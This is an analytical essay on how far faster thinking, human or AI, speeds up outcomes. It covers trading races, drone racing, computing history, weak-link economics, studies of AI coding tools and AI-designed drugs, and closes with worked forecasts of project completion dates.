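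The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds, and the average was 79 microseconds. The races in one share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22 per cent of the value traded. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

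An average race was worth only about £2, but races in British shares were worth about £60 million a year in total. Aquilina and colleagues estimate a total of about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They assume that other exchanges work much like London's, and they leave out currencies, government bonds and futures.

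These figures give a rough upper limit on what a firm could earn from much greater speed. The most successful firm already won 21 per cent of FTSE 100 races. If it became a thousand times faster than its nearest rival and won every race, it would still win less than five times as many. The gain might not last, because other firms would post fewer quotes if they were certain to be sniped.

A very fast firm could use part of its lead to think. If it decides a thousand times faster than its rival, it can do several hundred times as much calculation and still answer first. Aquilina and colleagues found that about 22 per cent of races were unprofitable when they valued the trade one second later, so better judgement about when to race would be worth something. But this gain comes from longer thinking, which usually has diminishing returns.

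### Keeping up with a changing process

In some tasks a physical process, rather than a rival, sets how fast one must be. A driver on an icy road has to correct each skid before losing control of the car, and once the corrections are quick enough to do that, making them sooner gains nothing.

Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, found a sharp threshold of this kind in more than a year of data from a Chicago futures exchange. The exchange sends out news of trades and quotes in small packets, at least about 7.5 microseconds apart. If a computer handles each packet within that time, no queue forms, however busy the market is. A slower computer falls behind during bursts. In simulations with the real arrival times, when a computer needed 16 microseconds to handle each packet, the slowest one in a hundred took about twice that long, including time in the queue. When it needed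 32 microseconds, they took four to five times that long. Getting below 7.5 microseconds doesn't reduce queueing any further, although a faster computer may still win more races.

Balancing a stick on a fingertip shows the same thing without a sharp threshold. As the stick starts to fall, its tilt grows by a factor of e^(d/τ) during a reaction delay d, where τ is about 0.26 seconds for a one-metre stick and 0.08 seconds for a 10-centimetre stick. The table gives the growth in tilt before a correction begins.

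| Reaction delay | One-metre stick | Ten-centimetre stick |
|---|---|---|
| 220 milliseconds | 2.3 times | 14 times |
| 40 milliseconds | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.22 microseconds | 1.000001 times | 1.000003 times |

In 2022 Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions around a course of gates. It won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time. Expert human pilots take about 220 milliseconds on average to turn what they see into a command, and Swift took 40. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies about six metres in 220 milliseconds and about one metre in 40, so the difference matters a lot. Tighter turns also helped Swift win. Most of its losses came from collisions, which quicker reactions alone might not have prevented.

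In the last row of the table, a mind a million times faster than the human pilots would cut the distance the drone flies blind from Swift's one metre to six thousandths of a millimetre. But Swift's camera took 30 pictures a second, so the mind would wait 33 milliseconds for each new picture, and the motors would still need time to change speed. Swift, which reacted 5.5 times faster than the pilots, already had most of the benefit available from faster reactions.

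### Speed in conflict

The American fighter pilot John Boyd described conflict as a repeated cycle in which each side observes, makes sense of what it sees, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has responded to the last change. A mind that thinks a million times faster would get a million moves for each of its opponent's only if the moves themselves took almost no time.

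Suppose an army staff spends 6 hours planning each move and the troops take 18 hours to carry it out. With instant planning, the cycle falls from 24 hours to 18, so the faster side makes four moves to the other side's three. Now suppose an attacker on a computer network needs an hour to plan each step and one second to carry it out. With instant planning, the attacker can take about 3,600 steps for each one a human defender takes, and can finish the attack before the defender has understood its first step.

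The German response to the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944 shows both parts of the cycle, deciding and acting. Early that morning, German commanders asked for permission to use two armoured divisions held in reserve. Permission took about ten hours to arrive. A faster decision would have saved those hours, which may have been worth far more than ten hours later in the campaign because the landing forces were weakest on the first day. But one of the divisions, Panzer Lehr, then needed roughly two more days to reach the front under air attack, and faster decisions at headquarters would not have shortened that journey.

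Games give a cleaner test of reactions, because designers can change the delay and nothing else. In 2018 OpenAI increased the reaction time of its program for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight over a map, from 80 milliseconds to 200. OpenAI saw no sign that the program played differently, and attributed its strength more to teamwork than to reflexes. The following year a later version beat the world champions. This suggests that choosing good moves can matter more than making each small move before the opponent does. It doesn't show that faster thinking is useless in strategy, because the program's reaction time doesn't measure how much it can work out.

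A speed lead is decisive only if the fast side can complete its whole action, including the slow parts, before the other side can respond. Stealing a password may take seconds, and the victim may not notice for days. Building a fleet takes years, which gives a rival time to see the shipyards and build its own, even if the rival thinks a million times more slowly. The fast side may also depend on slower people, such as an allied government that takes a month to approve the use of its ports.

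The slower side can also prepare by disconnecting important machinery from the internet, keeping backups offline, or requiring two people to turn keys by hand. These precautions force a fast attacker to act through slow physical steps, where its lead is worth much less.

### Who gains from being first?

In a race, the winner's gain can be very different from everyone's combined gain. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the trading race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of £10 million, and becoming fast costs £3 million. If neither pays, they win equally often and average £5 million each. If only one pays, it wins everything and keeps £7 million. If both pay, they again win equally often, but average only £2 million each after the cost. Each firm does better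 by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay, spending £6 million between them without either getting ahead.

In the model that Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, presents, new firms keep joining the race until there is no profit left in it. The totals then balance:

what investors pay through worse prices = number of fast firms × cost of speed for each

If the prize is £60 million a year and speed costs each firm £10 million, six firms take part. If the cost falls to £5 million, twelve take part, and they still spend £60 million between them. Real firms may well keep some of the prize, since six of them won 82 per cent of the London races. Whether firms spend the prize or keep it, investors pay for it, because firms that post quotes charge more to cover their losses from sniping. Aquilina and colleagues put the amount at about £4.20 for every £100,000 traded, and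 estimate that ending the races would make trading 17 per cent cheaper for investors.

Fast trading has also had benefits. Trading costs fell substantially as computers replaced people on trading floors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The later competition over microseconds is harder to defend. Budish points out that companies publish their earnings about once every 8 billion milliseconds, so learning the news three milliseconds sooner can hardly help anyone decide which companies deserve investment. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites a study of the Nasdaq exchange in which faster trading reduced the amount available to buy or sell near the current price.

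Different trading rules can remove most of the reward for speed. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. If news arrives at a random moment, a trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival benefits only when the news comes in the last 10 microseconds before the deadline, about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise both traders' orders arrive in time, and the one offering the better price wins.

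The same difference between private and total gain can arise in research. The drug project from earlier needs five years of human thinking and 830 days of waiting for tests. If one company has a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, another has one that thinks a million times faster, and both wait equally long for tests, the second company finishes about 44 hours sooner. If the first to finish gets exclusive rights worth £1 billion, those 44 hours are worth £1 billion to the company. If the drug is worth £1 million a day to patients, they gain less than £2 million from having it 44 hours sooner.

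If the only competitor were a human team, the company would win the same £1 billion, but patients would get the drug five years sooner, a benefit of about £1.8 billion. The total gain would be about a thousand times larger than in the other case.

In practice, luck would probably decide the race between the two fast companies. If random delays in recruiting patients and getting approval make their finishing times differ by a month or so, a 44-hour lead raises the second company's chance of winning from 50 per cent to only about 52. Trading firms can profit from a lead of a few microseconds because the random delays in their races are even smaller.

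## What have large speedups of thinking done so far?

Nobody has built a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, but machines have sped up one mental task, arithmetic, by far more than that. People once did it in their heads, on paper or with an abacus.

### A trillion-fold speedup of arithmetic

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared 253 calculating devices with a person working by hand. One unit of computing power on his scale is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. He measured the improvement between 1850 and 2006 in three ways.

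| What Nordhaus measured | Improvement from 1850 to 2006 |
|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 2.05 trillion-fold |
| Calculations per dollar, after inflation | 7.1 trillion-fold |
| Calculations for the price of an hour's labour | 73 trillion-fold |

The first row measures speed. A computer at that speed does 65,000 years of hand arithmetic in one second. The other two rows measure cost, and the third figure is about ten times the second because an hour's wages bought about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850.

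These figures are rough. Estimates for the earliest machines differ by up to a factor of three, and the tasks changed over time, from adding up ledgers to playing chess and recognising faces. But a threefold error hardly matters on a scale of trillions. The cost of computing kept falling rapidly after 2006, though more slowly from the mid-2010s (Coyle and Hampton, 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*).

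The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 did arithmetic only about 18 times faster than a person. Machines passed a million times human speed in the 1960s, and by 2000 to 2006 the typical machine was 839 billion times faster. Yet American productivity grew more slowly between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s than in the decades before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were showing up everywhere except in the productivity statistics. From 1850 to 2006, output per American rose roughly 17-fold, and much of that came from things like engines and electricity.

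This comparison somewhat understates the contribution of arithmetic. Fast calculation made new things possible, such as medical scanners, which turn millions of measurements into a picture while the patient waits. No team of clerks could have worked fast enough to do that, however much they were paid, and economic statistics may undercount its value. Even so, the world clearly doesn't accomplish a trillion times more than it did in 1850.

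Early calculating machines sped up arithmetic more than they sped up the whole job, because people still had to prepare or enter the data. In 1909 the Burroughs company timed a clerk adding columns of numbers, and its adding machine cut the work from nine minutes by hand to a minute and a half. That was only six times faster, because the clerk still had to enter every number. Machines that read punched cards took in data much more quickly. In a government test in 1889, Herman Hollerith's tabulator counted 10,491 cards in five and a half hours, or about one every two seconds, though someone had to punch the cards first. Once electronic computers could read their own data, the slow steps were writing the program and deciding what to calculate.

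Deciding what to calculate is still slow. Benjamin Jones, whose model of research appeared earlier, reached a similar conclusion because progress in economics didn't accelerate dramatically when computers made regression analysis almost instant. He also reports the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed some of the most important calculations but people still do a large share of the important research tasks. One reason is that a new tool can create new work for people, as when a physicist has to interpret the results of a thousand simulations.

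### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles I. Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) makes the same point about computers in general. He notes that a 100-million-fold increase in transistors hasn't made people 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks "weak links" because they limit how much the whole process can produce.

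Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how much weak links have mattered. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks, each done by people or by machines, and assume that having plenty of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. They estimate from American industry data that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster, on average, than people improved at theirs.

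Their most useful result for the linear claim is an estimate of what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual rate after 1950 but had never taken over any task that people still did in that year. Between 1950 and 2023, American business would have had 87 per cent less growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Most of the benefit of better machines therefore came from using them for more tasks, rather than from improving them at tasks they already did.

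The 87 per cent is an indirect estimate. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks machines took over in each year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to reconstruct one, a step they call "heroic". They also assume from the start that tasks are poor substitutes for each other, which makes weak links important in any history they model. They warn that the numbers in this preliminary draft may change.

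The same reasoning gives a quick estimate of how much unlimited speed at one task would raise total output. Suppose software accounts for 2 per cent of the economy and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is one-half. If software became unlimited and free while everything else stayed the same, total output would rise by about 2 per cent.

Benjamin Jones adds that weak links can occur at two levels, with the slowest tasks holding back each field of research and the slowest fields holding back the economy. If half of all fields made progress ten times faster and the other half didn't change, the harmonic mean of their rates of progress would rise only 1.8-fold. He also gives the example of AlphaFold, which enormously sped up finding a protein's structure but has sped up drug design as a whole much less.

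#### Could a general mind take over the slow tasks?

One could reply that arithmetic is only one narrow task. Even a much faster calculator can't choose a hypothesis, but an AI might choose one, write the program, run it and interpret the result. A mind that could do nearly everything would leave few steps where people slow the work down.

Jones and Tonetti's own model partly supports this. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, growth accelerates so slowly that it reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In a second scenario, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. Growth then becomes explosive, but only once machines take over the last weak links, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Incomes can't actually be infinite, so the model stops applying at that point.

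Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. In Charles Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, who takes the optimists' side in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones allows.

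This disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to do the slow tasks. The history of arithmetic can't settle it, because no calculator was a general mind. That history is good evidence against expecting much from a huge speedup of a few tasks, but it provides little evidence about a mind that can do all the thinking in a project and has to wait only for the other work.

### From writing code to releasing software

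Software is a better test than arithmetic because AI tools now do several of the steps in making it. Programmers save a set of related changes as a "commit". When they finish a piece of work, they open a "pull request" so that colleagues can review the changes and merge them into the main program. From time to time they package the program as a "release" for people to use.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared programmers who began using an AI tool with programmers from the same week a year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete tools that complete lines as the programmer types, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work on a task alone.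 The table shows the combined effect of using all three.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step from writing code to the final result, and this holds for each kind of tool. The line-completing tool raised lines of code by 228 per cent but releases by only 10 per cent. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

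If the 17-fold increase in code were a 17-fold speedup in writing it, then by Amdahl's law the 1.3-fold increase in releases would imply that writing code was about a quarter of the work of producing a release. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases to only 1.32 times the original number. This is only a rough guide, since an AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job.

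Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each step needs both the output of the previous step and some human effort. They estimate a σ of 0.25 between the two, a tighter bottleneck than any in the earlier table for AI research. If two such inputs are equally important, an unlimited supply of one raises output by only 26 per cent. They think the slow steps are human ones, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps.

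The study also looked at whether people were using more software. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and a little in Google's Play Store, while SourceForge, an older site for downloading programs, saw little change. But total use of the new apps in their first three months was no higher than it had been for earlier ones, and a growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't show which, but in either case writing code faster doesn't give customers more time to use software.

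In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer says programmers tell him they can now do in minutes what used to take a whole day. That may well be true of the task they have in mind. Doing an eight-hour day's coding in ten minutes would be a 48-fold speedup, which is compatible with a 30 per cent rise in releases.

The study has important limits. The programmers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been starting a busy period anyway, although the matching should reduce this problem. The study measures quality only indirectly and leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use. The tools are also improving quickly, so later ones may take over more of the slow steps.

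#### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using the company's records for 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026.

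The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active programmers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months, to separate the effect of the tools from other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI made programmers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Output rose about 12 per cent when a programmer first used AI and kept growing as they used it more. The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Two other methods gave average effects of roughly 14 to 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, though He and colleagues think these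 methods understate a gain that grows over time.

Programmers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The extra work went mainly into new features and bug fixes. None of this shows how much the extra code was worth to customers.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The gain may be smaller because older code is harder for an AI to understand, or because of the languages it is written in.

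Reviewing soon became the slow step. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Once a person had started to review an AI-written pull request, it took about 20 per cent longer to merge than a similar one written without AI.

The company responded by automating much of the reviewing too.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
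|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

When a human step became the bottleneck, the company gave part of it to a machine, as the optimists would predict. It is less clear whether the machine did it as well as people did. Programmers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but many faults take longer to appear. If the AI reviewers miss them, the company has only postponed some of the work.

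Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on one AI tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per programmer, while pull requests per programmer rose 1.7-fold. The company put no limit on spending and was unusually keen on AI, so He and colleagues consider their results closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

AI has achieved a much larger speedup on at least one big programming project. Bun is a popular set of tools for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in April 2021 in a language called Zig. In 2026 he used AI to rewrite the whole program in another language, Rust, and got more than half a million lines of code in 11 days. This account comes from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), which discloses that he works for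 Anthropic, the company that owns Bun and made the model he used, an early version of Claude Fable 5.

The original program took about five years to reach this point, or roughly 165 times as long as the rewrite. But that ratio greatly overstates the speedup, because the five years included deciding what Bun should do, finding out what its users needed and fixing problems they reported. The rewrite could copy the results of all that work from the existing code.

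The AI could also check its own work. Bun already had a large collection of automatic tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains that they were written in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, and not in Zig. The same tests would therefore work on the new version. The AI could write some code, run the tests, see what failed and try again without waiting for a person. Rust's compiler provided another check, since it rejects many memory mistakes that Zig allows.

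The project may have needed thousands of rounds, but each had to wait only for the code to compile and the tests to run. If a round took ten minutes, one agent could complete nearly 1,600 in 11 days, and several agents working on different files could complete more. If each round had needed a day of human review, 1,600 rounds in a row would have taken more than four years.

People still did some of the slow work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner and Claude spent about three hours working out how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust before the AI wrote any code. They saved the result as a guide for the AI. According to the account Willison quotes, Sumner then spent most of the 11 days watching the agents. He read their output for bugs and told Claude to change its procedure when something went wrong. He hadn't expected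 the experiment to work, and decided to keep the new version only after a large share of the tests had passed.

The new code appeared at more than 45,000 lines a day, too fast for anyone to read it all, so people had to trust the tests. That is reasonable for a program whose correct behaviour is already well defined, but most new software has no such tests because nobody has yet decided exactly what it should do.

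### Inside AI companies

AI companies have more reason than anyone to speed up their own research with AI, and much of that research is programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code it merged. If Anthropic's engineers were writing as much code as they used to, the company would be producing more than five times as much code as before. But in September 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

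Both figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't check them. The second is perhaps more believable, since a company that sells AI has little to gain from saying that its product has not yet doubled the company's speed.

The two findings are consistent. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests, but their main estimate of the gain was only 1.46-fold. Similarly, if writing code takes up 40 per cent of an AI research project and Claude does four-fifths of it instantly, the project takes 68 per cent as long as before, a speedup of 1.47. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the project's total time, which includes the time researchers spend choosing experiments and waiting for them to run, and writing more code doesn't shorten a training run that already uses every available chip.

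The pace could still increase if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. This feedback loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, according to the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues given earlier. Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 9 per cent to research productivity, but the loop would need 15 per cent. A ten-point rise therefore makes research about 2.4 times as productive, when it would need to be about four times as productive. At 9 per cent, progress can keep accelerating only if companies keep adding people, chips or data.

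### Drugs designed with AI

Medicine has the longest waits of any of these cases. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates of how long each stage of drug development typically takes. The table compares these times with two scenarios in which AI cuts the search for a suitable molecule to 18 months or to zero.

| Stage | Typical duration | With an 18-month search | With an instant search |
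|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a suitable molecule | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 0 |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase I trial (mainly safety) | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Phase II trial (first signs of benefit) | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Phase III trial (large test of benefit) | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
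| Total | 13.5 years | 10.5 years | 9 years |
| Overall speedup | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The 18-month figure comes from rentosertib, a drug that Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule. By its own account, the company took about 18 months to go from starting the search for a protein to having a molecule ready for safety tests. The comparison with a typical project is only approximate, but even a search half as fast would be a large improvement.

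The trials went at the usual pace. A Phase II trial of rentosertib in China, with 71 patients, began in mid-2023, and Insilico announced the main results in late 2024. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks, so most of that time went on finding patients, following them up and analysing the data. Over the 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients on the highest dose could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. That is encouraging, but each of those groups had fewer than 20 patients. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

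Finding a drug candidate quickly doesn't guarantee that it will succeed in trials. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma, announced that DSP-1181, a drug designed with AI to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering its first human trial. They said they had found the molecule in under a year. But the drug did not meet the criteria for success in the Phase I trial, and development stopped.

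Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physical simulation with machine learning, and Takeda later bought the drug. Takeda began its Phase III trials in late 2023 and announced positive results about two years later, in December 2025, which is close to the typical duration in the table. Computers helped find the molecule, but they could not make psoriasis clear up sooner or show the effects of a year's treatment in less than a year.

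AI may help more by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, so a company usually pays for several failures to get one success. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the trials of molecules discovered with AI and found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase I, compared with roughly half of drugs in general. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate.

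If the Phase I result held up and nothing else changed, companies would get about 1.7 times as many successful drugs from the same number of Phase I trials. But 24 molecules is a small sample, and some of the companies may have targeted proteins that researchers already understood well, which would make success in early trials more likely. AI-discovered drugs have so far done no better than others in Phase II, the first real test of whether a drug works in patients.

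## How should a forecaster use a speedup number?

A speedup number is one input to a forecast, and often not the most important one. A forecaster can turn it into a date in six steps:

1. Name an outcome that an outsider could check. "A regulator approves a new osteoporosis drug" will do, but "AI transforms medicine" won't.
2. Find out how long the outcome takes today, and split that time into thinking and waiting.
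3. Count the rounds that must follow one another, and find the latency of each.
4. Choose a returns curve, to estimate how much thinking the outcome needs.
5. Decide which waits someone could shorten, and by when.
6. Add the thinking time to the waits under favourable, middling and unfavourable assumptions, and give the results as dates.

In step 2, forecasters can easily forget the time that other people take. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a task that Claude did in five minutes and a person then took a few days to check. If the checking took three days, an infinitely fast Claude would have finished the whole job only about 0.1 per cent sooner. But some apparent waits are time that other people spend thinking. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and two biology institutes are using AI agents to reduce delays in analysis, annotation and coordination, which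 can stretch research into years. If AI can do that work, the time it takes should be counted as thinking time.

Step 4 depends on the kind of outcome. If the outcome is a score, such as a chess rating, the gain from speed may be roughly logarithmic. If it is a fixed goal, such as a proof, the forecaster needs to know how many years of thinking the goal requires. The time a human would need is a starting point, but a less able mind may need many times more, as the older versions of Stockfish did, and it may never succeed. A forecast should give a separate probability that the mind never succeeds, because a date can't express that possibility.

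The "by when" in step 5 matters because a shortcut helps only the projects that start after it exists. In osteoporosis, for example, researchers could test a drug much sooner by measuring bone density than by waiting for fractures. Qualifying that measurement for use in trials took 12 years of effort, according to *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) by Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster drug trials. The obstacles were data scattered among companies, a shortage of people willing to pay for something that would help everyone, and a long, opaque approval process, rather than the science.

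Dates are more useful in a forecast than multipliers because a threefold speedup saves four months on a six-month project but nine years on a drug that takes 13.5 years to develop.

### Three worked forecasts

Suppose that on 1 January 2030 (an arbitrary date) minds as able as today's experts take over all the thinking in a project. Each mind replaces one person, so only s changes. The table shows how long three projects take today. The totals come from real cases, but the splits are partly guesses.

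| Project | Total today | Thinking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that software can check | 11.5 years | Nearly all of it | 8 days |
| A large software product with users | 5 years | 4 years | 1 year and 11 days |
| A new drug, from first search to approval | 13.5 years | 4.5 years | 9 years |

The Kepler conjecture says that equal balls can't be stacked more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. In 2003 the mathematician Thomas Hales started a project to rewrite his proof in a form that software could check, and his team finished in August 2014. The longest part of the check took about 156 hours on 32 processor cores. If we also assume 10,000 smaller checks during the project, run one after another for 10 seconds each, the total wait is 7.7 days.

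A mind that thinks a thousand times faster does 11.5 years of thinking in 4.2 days. The waits add just under eight days, so it finishes in about 12 days. A mind that thinks a million times faster does the thinking in six minutes and finishes in just under eight days. In the favourable case, the project rents 100 times as many cores and each small check takes a second, which cuts the waits to a little over four hours. In the unfavourable case, the theorem needs 100 times as much thinking. This could easily happen with an open problem, because Hales had already found his proof when the project began.

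The software product is modelled on Bun, which took about five years to build. The main estimate includes 1,600 rounds of automatic tests at ten minutes each, or 11 days in total, and 12 successive releases, each of which users try for a month. In the favourable case, a round of tests takes a minute, and six releases are enough, with a week of use for each. In the unfavourable case, the product needs 24 monthly releases and ten times as much thinking.

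The drug's stages come from estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues published in 2010. The 4.5-year search for a molecule includes laboratory work. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a gene and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide about once a day. A round of designing, making and testing might take two weeks, so 25 rounds would take nearly a year. If one of the nine years after the search is thinking, such as planning trials and analysing results, the other eight years and the laboratory work add up to about nine years of waiting.

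In the favourable case, ten week-long laboratory rounds, six months of animal tests, and a year for trials and approval take about 20 months. The unfavourable case uses a less reliable but more recent figure. Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, quotes a social media user who found that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years from the first human test to approval. Adding a year in the laboratory and a year of animal tests brings the total to 16 years.

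Each cell below gives the middle estimate, with the range in brackets.

| Project | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 | s = 1,000,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 12 January 2030 (5 January 2030 to March 2031) | 8 January 2030 (1 to 9 January) | 8 January 2030 (1 to 8 January) |
| Software product | January 2031 (February 2030 to January 2032) | January 2031 (February 2030 to January 2032) | January 2031 (February 2030 to January 2032) |
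| Drug | January 2039 (September 2031 to January 2046) | January 2039 (September 2031 to January 2046) | January 2039 (September 2031 to January 2046) |

For the proof, the assumption that matters most depends on the speedup. At a thousand-fold, it is the amount of thinking, which moves the date by more than a year. At a million-fold, it is the final check, and renting more cores would bring the middle estimate forward from 8 January to 2 January. For the software, the assumptions that matter most are how many releases users have to try and how long they spend on each. Dropping one release saves a month, while going from a thousand-fold to a trillion-fold speedup saves a day and a half.

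For the drug, it is the length of the human trials, together with the success rate, which the table leaves out. All these dates assume that the first candidate works, but about 10 per cent of drugs entering human trials succeed, according to Teslo. If a candidate fails at the end of Phase II and the company starts again, that adds five to six years. Testing ten candidates at once gives a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, if their outcomes are independent. If better design, which would depend more on the mind's judgement than on its speed, raised the success rate to 50 per cent, four candidates would give a 94 per cent chance.

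### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known published forecast of this kind is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It begins when "powerful AI" arrives, meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei took this range from AI systems that already existed, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He doubts that such an AI would transform the world within days, but also that it would add very little. He lists five things that could hold it back:

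- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, equipment and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments can slow down a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power.
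- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first, but he thinks AI would find ways around most of them over time, except the laws of physics.

His optimism about biology rests on the claim that a few discoveries drive most of the progress. He estimates that major discoveries come about once a year and together account for more than half of all progress. In his account, they are usually tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR, a method of editing genes.

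He gives four reasons for thinking that more talent would produce such discoveries at least ten times faster. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects are often small and poorly funded, so money doesn't seem to be the main limit. He also thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different groups could work on them at the same time.

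These are reasonable grounds for expecting a large gain, but they don't measure it. The history of successful discoveries also leaves out the clever people whose ideas failed in the laboratory.

#### From millions of copies to ten times the pace

Amodei guesses that the rate of discovery would rise at least tenfold. A tenfold rise would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He doesn't multiply the number of copies by their speed to get his estimate.

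A forecaster can roughly check Amodei's figure by comparing the AIs with human researchers. McCarty says the United States has more than 500,000 life-science researchers. Five million AIs at 100 times human speed would do a thousand times as much thinking. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's simple model of technology, a thousand times the effort makes progress about ten times faster, which matches Amodei's figure. But one million AIs at ten times human speed would do only 20 times as much thinking as the researchers, and progress would be less than three times faster. The check leaves out researchers in other countries, which would lower both estimates, and the AIs' greater ability, which would raise them.

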